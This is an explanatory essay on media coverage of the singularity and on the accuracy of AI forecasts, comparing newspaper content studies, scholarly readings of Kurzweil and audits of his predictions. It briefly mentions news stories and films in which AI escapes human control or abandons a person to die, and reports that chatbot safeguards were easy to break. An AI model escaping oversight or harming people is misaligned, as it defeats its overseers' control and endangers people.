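In November 2026 Fortune published a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity". One of them, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), presents "Views on the Singularity" from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers. It groups their quotations under three questions: whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will ever be conscious. None of the six quotations contains the word "singularity", names a year, or mentions AI improving AI.

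According to Fortune's credits, four of the six quotations come from earlier work on other subjects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote his in an essay about how the company shapes its AI's character. Altman's comes from a podcast discussion of alignment. The philosopher Susan Schneider's comes from a magazine article warning that a person who enhances their brain too far may not survive as the same person. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote his in a blog post arguing that AI is not conscious and should stay that way. Fortune's editors presented these remarks as answers to a new question, whereas the reporters who covered Huang had left out the question he was answering.

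Some of the three themes are closer to the singularity than others. Whether AI will share human values bears on Good's condition that the last invention must be docile. Brain implants are central to the singularity as Kurzweil, one of the six, now defines it. Fortune discloses that he advises Subsense, a company working on brain-computer interfaces, so readers can take his interest in the subject into account.

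Consciousness has the weakest connection to the singularity. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on it, so a reader who accepts Suleyman's claim that AI feels nothing has learned nothing about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Readers of the package could easily think otherwise, because it uses "singularity" for both subjects. Two weeks after it appeared, Altman said that the world was on the eve of the singularity. Anyone who had learned the word from Fortune could reasonably have thought he was predicting conscious machines or chips in people's heads, but he was predicting neither.

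## What studies of news and popular books found

The cases of Huang and Altman show how a forecast can change between a recording and a headline, but a few prominent cases can't show what news readers usually see. That requires a content analysis, in which researchers choose a set of texts in advance, classify them by fixed rules and count the results. Several teams have done this for AI news and mostly found reporting on products and their faults, with little about superintelligence.

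Scholars who interpret popular books and films give a very different account from researchers who count newspaper articles. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, wrote that belief in transcendently intelligent computers, and in people moving their minds into machines, had become "ubiquitous" in Western public discussions of AI. If he was right, the newspaper studies should have found these ideas often.

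### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz started with more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and tick boxes for particular hopes and concerns.

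Two categories covered the singularity, one for paragraphs in which it benefits humanity, for example by bringing immortality, and one for paragraphs in which it harms humanity, for example because machines replace or kill people. Losing control of AI and merging with AI had their own categories. These categories overlap. Kurzweil now defines the singularity as a merger of people and AI, so a paragraph about his forecast could fit two of them.

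Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and worry about jobs also increased. Hope for AI in healthcare and education grew too, as did approval of merging with machines. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988, at the start of a slump in the field. Fast and Horvitz charted the two singularity labels but did not discuss them among their main trends.

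*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, wrongly describes coverage over the same thirty years as shifting from largely optimistic to more critical. Particular criticisms became more common, but coverage remained optimistic on balance.

The labels for rare themes are less reliable than the overall trends because one worker's tick was enough to apply a label. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on one theme, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked.

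| Ticks required | Labelled paragraphs that really had the theme | Known examples of the theme that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100% in the top row follows from the method. The researchers checked only paragraphs that at least one of the three workers had ticked, so they could not know what all three had missed.

They chose the lenient rule because many themes were sparse (losing control of AI came up only 231 times in the whole collection) and a stricter rule would have discarded many of the examples. But false labels make up a larger share of the total when a theme is rare. Suppose each worker wrongly ticks a given box once in 500 paragraphs and never misses a real example. Across 8,000 paragraphs, three workers would produce nearly 50 false labels. If 400 paragraphs contain the theme, about a tenth of the labels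 are wrong, but if only 40 do, more than half are.

The 81% for military uses is therefore a poor guide to the singularity labels, which probably applied to far fewer paragraphs. But a steady rate of false alarms would not create a rising trend, so the growth in fear of losing control is more trustworthy than the exact number of mentions. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, but they used software trained on the newspaper labels, so this check was not fully independent.

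### Three newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, read a much smaller sample more closely. They chose 208 articles that three US dailies published between July 2021 and June 2022: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Every article dealt with AI in its title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, and they agreed closely when tested on part of the sample.

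Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. In *The Wall Street Journal*, articles that mainly stressed benefits outnumbered those that mainly stressed costs by about two to one. In *The Washington Post*, 29% mainly stressed benefits and 50% mainly stressed costs. Vicsek and colleagues found an even larger difference when they sorted the articles by whom the reporters had cited.

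| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only other people, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Like company staff, university researchers who described systems from their own laboratories count as "invested" because they have a stake in those systems. They too spoke warmly of their work.

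The gap between 71% and 12% is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the sources determined the tone. Reporters call the company when they cover a product launch and its critics when they cover a scandal, so the subject could account for both the sources and the tone. Reporters also don't always adopt their sources' enthusiasm. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still stressed costs, mostly because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*.

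The articles almost never used the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and when they did, it was usually to criticize unrealistic visions. About 90% of the articles concentrated on the present, and more than half described AI's shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Complaints that AI had disappointed were more common than grand promises. The promises tended to take up only a sentence or two and to come from people in the industry. Most articles that compared the future with the present predicted that AI would improve.

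These results come from a quiet year, after coverage in the three newspapers had peaked in 2019 and declined, and before it surged again in 2023. The sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a daily news subject. It also excludes podcasts, so it would have left out Fridman's 2022 interview with Kurzweil regardless of its release date.

Vicsek and colleagues also defined hype narrowly, counting only extravagant optimism. A columnist predicting human extinction would therefore have raised the tally of costs but not the tally of hype. They acknowledge the omission and recommend that later studies include "doomsday hype", which seems to have grown since ChatGPT. The omission matters for the singularity because people who predict disaster from it can make claims as extravagant as its enthusiasts do.

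### How much of the news starts with industry

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, finds that most research contradicts a complaint often made by people who work in technology, that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. In 2018 a team at the institute led by J. Scott Brennen found that nearly 60% of UK news articles on AI were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found much the same, with very few critical voices.

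Most of this work predates the boom in generative AI. Early research on UK headlines since then found that they alternated between presenting AI as a solution to society's problems and as an imminent danger, which is closer to what the technologists complain about.

Brennen's team also read the coverage for its overall message and concluded that it led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies able to solve nearly any problem. Readers could form that expectation even if no single article stated it. When one article reports on software that reads scans and others on software that drives or trades shares, a reader who sees "AI" in every headline may assume that a single capable system is behind them all. The near-absence of "artificial general intelligence" from the three US newspapers doesn't rule this out, because counting a term will miss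 an idea that readers piece together without it.

### Counts that include the ChatGPT years

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, examined 31,252 online articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The articles came from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that described some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories.

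Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles, 37% of the American ones and 25% of the Israeli ones. The share that mentioned deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31% in the US to 39% in Australia. All these percentages exclude articles that reported no harm, so they don't show whether coverage as a whole was gloomy.

The category closest to the singularity covers unsafe AI systems, their failures and their limitations. It accounted for about a fifth of the American articles, but it includes both human extinction and ordinary malfunctions. The examples Allaham and colleagues quote suggest that coverage in this category differed by political leaning. Right-leaning US outlets warned that AI might annihilate humankind or escape control, while left-leaning ones reported that ChatGPT's safeguards were crude and easy to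 break. The researchers didn't count the two kinds of story separately, so it's unclear how common either was.

Their software also downloaded fewer than a fifth of the articles it looked for, because many pages were missing or behind paywalls. The sample therefore leans towards free websites, whereas Vicsek and colleagues studied three newspapers that charge for access. Free sites may have mentioned extinction more often than the elite press did, but the two studies covered different years and used different coding rules, so their results cannot be compared directly.

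The most recent count, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects. The AI articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models summarised the moral of each story in a sentence and picked out keywords. North American stories more often had morals about risk, greed and exploitation, while stories from elsewhere more often had morals about progress and cooperation.

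Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. The North American comparison articles, on other subjects, were even more negative, at 41%. This suggests that the region's AI coverage reflects a generally more negative style of journalism rather than an unusual fear of AI.

They also adjusted statistically for negative sentiment, which cut North America's lead in cautionary morals from 15 percentage points to 5. That result is harder to interpret, because an article warning that AI may escape human control is negative largely because of the warning, so adjusting for negativity also removes some of the caution it is supposed to isolate. Government influence may also explain part of the regional difference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found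 national pride and almost no discussion of risk.

Neither team coded AGI or superintelligence as a separate subject, and both collections end in autumn 2024. The studies therefore can't show how often these ideas appeared in 2026, when chief executives were telling interviewers that AGI or the singularity had arrived.

### Apocalypse in popular science

Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied books, chiefly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci calls their outlook "Apocalyptic AI" because it follows the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In those texts, God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and the faithful will receive glorified bodies and live for ever in a purified kingdom. All of this follows a plan that nobody can alter.

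Moravec and Kurzweil put evolution and technology in God's place. In their account, people suffer because the body learns slowly, forgets and dies. They predict that people will soon copy their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual world, where enough computing power could even bring back the dead as simulations. They also present this future as inevitable.

Kurzweil's resemblance to religious writers is close, and he has called this work a "spiritual quest". The resemblance is weaker for some other writers Geraci includes. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. It hardly applies to Good or Chalmers, whose arguments about machines designing better machines don't depend on eternal life. The religious parallel therefore fits one version of the singularity, the one that reached the most readers.

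Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow an object to be sacred without any coming apocalypse. Shinto priests sometimes performed rites when factories installed their first robots. Japan differs from the US in many other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that religion explains how people respond to robots. But it does show that a society can welcome advanced machines without a story in which the machines end the present age.

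To show that Apocalyptic AI had influence, Geraci gathered evidence from several places:

- In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of over 385,000, published a special report on the singularity.
- Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill.
- More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme.
- In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books.

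Each item shows that the ideas had reached people with money, expertise or power, but "ubiquitous" is too strong. Most contributors to the magazine's report thought the singularity was very distant or impossible. The survey recruited people through robotics websites, where such books would be unusually popular. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never before discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. One newspaper also mentioned losing control of AI only 231 times in thirty years.

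### Film plots and the hypotheses behind them

Eden complains that critics attack the robot uprising seen in films instead of the danger from indifferent machines. Eden calls the film version "pulp" and compares it to the legend of the Golem. Eden also says that an Ars Technica article meant to debunk myths about AI itself confused the singularity of machines with that of enhanced people.

Eden edited a collection of academic essays on the singularity and has an interest in distinguishing them from *The Terminator*. The complaint also rests on a few examples, with no count of how often critics make the mistake. But the distinction is sound, and it affects which precautions make sense. An engineer who feared that machines would hate people would try to keep them from developing emotions, but that would not protect against a machine that pursued a badly chosen goal and had no feelings about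 people.

Some films depart from the pulp story. Goode discusses *Ex Machina*, in which a robot escapes and, indifferent to the man who helped her, leaves him to die. Eden counts the film among the more rational portrayals. In *Her*, an AI companion outgrows her user and joins other AIs. These plots are much closer to the danger theorists describe, so a viewer's idea of the risk may depend on which films they have seen.

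The counting studies can't measure this difference. Fast and Horvitz gave their workers both Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples of losing control of AI, so paragraphs mocking killer robots and paragraphs explaining the danger of an indifferent AI could get the same label. The tripling in that label's use may reflect better-informed worry, more *Terminator* jokes or some of each.

Goode is also more forgiving of popular stories than Eden is. Goode thinks public debate needs "evocative stories" as well as facts, because few people will take up a subject this technical and this far in the future unless something catches their imagination. Goode calls the singularity "an animating myth for the digital age", meaning a story that people retell to make sense of change, whether or not it is true.

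Such a myth can still distort people's priorities. Goode cites Kurzweil's remark that there is "plenty of time" to deal with climate change because solar power follows the same law of accelerating returns as computing. Someone who believes the law makes this growth inevitable has less reason to ask whether people will build the solar panels.

### The language of inevitability

Other writers share Kurzweil's habit of treating the future as settled. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit through four decades of writing about AI. In 1983, Vinge claimed that people could be surer of the singularity than of the technical steps that would produce it. Kurzweil called it "our destiny". In a 2021 essay, Altman described the coming technological future as "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman tries to distance himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023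 book about AI, but he writes as though almost nobody could resist technology's momentum.

The habit is older than computers. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams worked out how quickly coal extraction was doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's data are different and much better, so the failure of that forecast doesn't refute him, but it is a good reason to ask why his curve should continue when Adams's didn't.

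Fisher and Severini think that more cautious writers have inherited some of the same assumptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's kind of argument and relied on surveys of AI experts. But about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and people who answer questions about AGI probably already take it seriously. These are fair criticisms of the sample, but they don't show that the experts got their predicted dates from singularity books. Fisher and Severini consider that likely but do not test it.

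Fisher and Severini also argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. If governments and companies are certain that someone will build AGI, each has a reason to try to build it first. The sociology of expectations describes this mechanism, which could operate even if most of the public had never heard of the singularity. Fisher and Severini support the argument with reasoning and quotations, but showing that this has happened would require examining particular investment decisions and finding out what the investors believed.

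Interpretive scholars, like headline writers, can overstate a writer's certainty by selectively quoting confident sentences. Fisher and Severini present Vinge as believing the singularity was inevitable. That fits his 1983 article, but Vinge conceded in his 1993 essay that it might never happen.

The existing counts didn't record the words needed to check this claim. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to treat possible and certain benefits alike, unless the article called a benefit unlikely. "AI will cure cancer" and "AI might one day help to cure cancer" therefore received the same code. This scheme discards the probability, which is one of the five parts of a forecast and the part that changes when someone calls the future inevitable. A researcher could test the claim by counting how often forecasts in a fixed sample use "will", "may" and "if".

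### Does the religious comparison refute the forecast?

Critics have long mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", a reference to the Christian belief that Christ will carry the faithful to heaven. Eden objects that such dismissals make the debate look illegitimate before anyone has examined the arguments.

A forecast isn't false just because it resembles a religious story. In early 1945, a warning that one bomb could destroy a city in an instant would have resembled the story of Sodom, and by August it would have come true. The physics of the bomb justified such a warning, regardless of the biblical parallel.

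The scholars who draw the comparison mostly accept this. Geraci writes that the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence how the public discusses robots. Goode leaves open whether the myth is also false. Fisher and Severini say their main aim is not to discredit the belief in transformative AI, although they think its strongest form requires "a sort of faith in technology".

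People have told stories about eternal life and the end of the age for thousands of years, with and without good reasons, so the popularity of such a story is weak evidence that it is true. Someone who finds the singularity compelling has good reason to ask whether the argument or the prospect of never dying persuaded them. Readers drawn to predictions of doom have the same reason to check.

Comparing the singularity to religion is also a fair objection when a writer uses a quasi-religious idea as support. Kurzweil describes the growth of order as the purpose of the universe and the singularity as its next stage. Falling computer prices can't establish such a purpose, so a reader can accept all the price data and still reject the purpose. But to refute Chalmers's argument, a critic has to show that one of its premises is false, and pointing to the Book of Revelation doesn't do that.

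### How both groups can be right

The researchers who counted articles and those who interpreted books studied different media. Vicsek and colleagues examined daily journalism, where an editor may ask for a second source and an article usually needs a recent event, of which the singularity provides few. Geraci examined books, whose writers had hundreds of pages to present a theory of the future and no duty to include a critic. Someone who read all three newspapers in 2021 and then *The Singularity Is Near* would find two very different accounts of AI, and each group of researchers has described one of them well.

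The same speaker can also sound different in each medium. In the newspapers, grand predictions usually took up a sentence or two from someone in the industry, but that person might talk for two hours on a podcast. Fridman's listeners probably heard more about the singularity in one conversation with Kurzweil than those three newspapers printed in a year.

A count also gives every article equal weight. *Time*'s 2011 cover story on Kurzweil would count as one article in a content analysis, the same as a short report on a software update, though far more people remember it. The interpretive scholars instead choose works because they are striking. Their method suits studying what an influential book means, but it can't show how typical the book is.

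Geraci made a claim about public discussion in general, so the newspaper evidence counts against it even though the studies covered different media. But the 208 newspaper articles don't show that Americans rarely encountered the idea of superintelligence in 2022, because they could have come across it in a film, a bestseller or a video.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, show how researchers can combine the two methods. They used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI into topics, then read the texts that best represented each topic. They also discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. When software chooses the texts, it is harder for researchers to pick only those that fit a theory, and the interviews can reveal meanings that a word count would miss.

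Three debates recurred in the interviews: whether AI comes from deliberate design or emerges as developers add computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down. All three come up in arguments about the singularity, but also in many other arguments about AI, so how often they appear doesn't measure how often people make claims about the singularity. The interviews also can't show how people outside the field understand these debates.

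A similar study of the singularity would need to take a random sample of podcast episodes and popular books, and code AGI, superintelligence and the certainty of each forecast separately. None of the collections described here includes podcasts, where Kurzweil, Huang and Altman have explained their forecasts at the greatest length.

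## How futurists' predictions have turned out

Studies of media coverage count people's predictions but don't check whether they came true. Interviewers tend to answer that question by quoting a percentage. Kurzweil gave himself the 86% accuracy rating that Diamandis and Laporte quoted, although it sounds like the result of an independent check.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 86%

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together give an accuracy rate of 86%, and the first alone gives 78%.

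Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but looked likely to within a few years. He argued that the book dated its predictions only by decade, and that his critics had said the technologies would take decades or centuries, or would never arrive, not that he was two years early. This defence is reasonable. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one to start work in 2012, so anyone who had thought it a century away was much more wrong than he was. But the machine was not yet running when he wrote his defence, so he was relying on another forecast when he gave himself credit for the prediction.

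Kurzweil would apply the same rule to his best-known date. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet in that case, but Kurzweil argues that his own vision would still have been "essentially correct". Few listeners who hear "2029" in an interview will know that he allows this margin.

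The 147 predictions have also been misdescribed as Kurzweil's career record. *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu's long review of futurists' records, quotes Diamandis describing them as predictions Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's", but Kurzweil had graded only one book's predictions for one year.

Even the number 147 depends on judgement. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* prints another of Kurzweil's own tallies, which counts 108 predictions in the same book and rates 102 of them, or 94%, as correct or essentially correct. Counting near misses raises other futurists' scores too. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reports a futurist's grading of his own team's forecasts for 2025. He thought them "not quite as good" as Kurzweil's, with 66% correct against 78%. With the 22% that were near misses included, his team scores 88%, slightly ahead of Kurzweil.

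### One prediction, several grades

The fifth prediction on Kurzweil's list was that people in 2009 would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined by a body-sized network. He graded it essentially correct, giving the example of a person at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player or headset, a laptop and a printer. He said that many of these devices contain more than one computer, which brought the total "close to a dozen", and that chips with several processing cores would soon push it higher.

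A strict grader would take "typically" to mean an ordinary person on an ordinary day, count devices instead of chips, and require the devices to be networked. Someone with a phone, a music player, a camera and a laptop had four computers, which were mostly not connected to one another. On that reading the prediction was false. Another grader might split the prediction into three claims: that people usually have computers on them, that they have at least a dozen, and that a network links them. Only the first was true in 2009.

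A single sentence of prediction can score one out of one, zero out of one, or one out of three, depending on how it is counted. Across the whole list, the same grades from Kurzweil can give a success rate of 78%, 86% or, if partly correct predictions also count as hits, 98%.

Near misses explain only eight percentage points, though. A bigger difference between graders comes from predictions that Kurzweil marked simply "correct". One was that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He replied that "personal computer" shouldn't mean only the product sold under that name, which is fair, since a smartphone is a computer. But some of his examples were phones in shirt pockets and a jacket with 18 compartments for gadgets, and those devices are carried in clothing rather than embedded in it.

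### What other graders found

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked nine volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009. He divided the text into 172 statements, which the volunteers marked true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Under the rules in a companion post, predictions had until 2011 to come true, but Kurzweil got no benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. Armstrong told the volunteers that a real prediction would have let someone in 1999 profit by believing it.

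The nine volunteers produced 531 grades, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and the book's predictions about 2019, which did worse. The volunteers unanimously marked five predictions false, all of them about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. Kurzweil did better on privacy. He had expected people to use near-unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did.

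| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 171 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% |

Luu's 7% covers a different set of predictions from the 86%. It comes from a Wikipedia list of predictions from several books, which Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Luu graded each prediction as written, gave no credit for near misses, and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 with some doubtful cases included. The list omits one of Kurzweil's best predictions, that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about the end of the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

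Luu also criticises Armstrong's arithmetic. The percentages are shares of all the grades, not of the predictions, and because volunteers could skip statements, those who graded more counted more. One person graded all 172 statements for 2009 and supplied almost a third of the grades, although Armstrong got much the same result after weighting the volunteers equally. For 2019, Luu averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 rounded to "true", whereas 12% of the individual grades were "true".

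Averaging the volunteers' grades for each prediction isn't clearly a better measure. If eight volunteers mark a prediction true and two mark it false, the average rounds to "weakly true", so a prediction reaches either end of the scale only when nearly everyone agrees. Averaging also reduces the share of outright failures, from about half of the grades to 32 of the 105 predictions. The 12% and 3% figures measure different things, and both are far below 86%.

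None of these audits includes a standard of comparison. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", reasoning that even 30% was far better than chance. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he admitted that his comparison was a subjective impression. Some statements were also much easier to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50%.

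Someone can therefore get a high percentage of predictions right just by making safe ones. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people with unrealistic expectations. That is an excellent record, but betting this way would not have led anyone in 1990 to expect the web. Luu thinks Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe too, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, in which case he deserves little credit for boldness.

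### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

In 2001, Kurzweil told his readers that most of them were "likely to be around to see the Singularity". Critics have long suspected that futurists serve their own hopes by predicting that life-saving technology will arrive just before they expect to die. This suspicion is known as the Maes–Garreau law.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of past forecasts, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and compared each date with an estimate of when the forecaster would die. The gaps varied widely rather than clustering around zero, and only a small minority of forecasters put AI close to their own expected death.

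The most common forecasts placed the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember to check it. The pattern doesn't prove that forecasters choose their dates with this in mind, but it is a good reason to be wary when a podcast guest says "twenty years".

The study became better known for another finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Anyone who still cites the study to show that AI experts know nothing special about timing is repeating the mistake, though correcting it doesn't show that experts forecast well. In a talk about the work, Armstrong drew a more lasting lesson, that forecasters should "spread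 those error bars" and add more caveats.

### The record of the sceptics

Sceptics make forecasts too, but they seldom give dates. In interviews, most say only that something is a long way off, which is too vague to grade. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who thinks most AI predictions are far too optimistic, is an exception. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) grades a list of predictions that he made on 1 January 2018 and promised to keep grading. Many take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so they are wrong if the event happens sooner.

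Mathematics has provided an unusually clear test of such predictions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts when AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports typical answers of a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some doubters said that AI could only recombine known techniques. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems.

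In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) calls the proof a huge surprise, and not only to sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

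Forecasting websites also gave dates that were too late. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved was September 2031, according to a related-questions list on isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). The middle half of the forecasts began in October 2028, two years after the problem was solved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected it to remain unproved until 2035.

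The optimists deserve some credit. Many LEAP experts who gave high odds had relied on the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians should solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 12 to 18 months. Others had dismissed this as corporate talk. The problem he meant turned out to be Navier–Stokes. He was wrong about which company would solve it, but his date was off by only a couple of months.

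However, sceptics' forecasts deserve the same attention to wording as Kurzweil's. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) drew a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 people, but it required the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude, so a strict grader might say the event hasn't happened yet. Some LEAP experts also gave low odds for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so they were forecasting when the prize would be awarded more than when the problem would be solved.

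One surprise can't show that a 20% forecast was wrong, because one in five events with those odds should happen. A run of forecasts is better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on mainly geopolitical questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters were further off than experts despite their record in geopolitics.

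Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a later set of forecasts and found that they had overestimated progress. It advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much, which is sensible after a single year. For the same reason, the events of autumn 2026 don't prove the optimists' other predictions.

### Current dates and what they refer to

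Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI once looked extreme. As late as 2018, the AI experts in one survey expected it around 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the latest large survey, puts the typical expert date at 2050 and the typical superforecaster's at 2047. The surveys used different definitions, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but it is towards Kurzweil's date, which he has not changed.

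The survey behind the 2050 date asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on most such work. Experts gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, and the median of 2050 applies only if it does. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the result.

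| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | The same software tasks | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Kurzweil | People merge with AI | 2045 |

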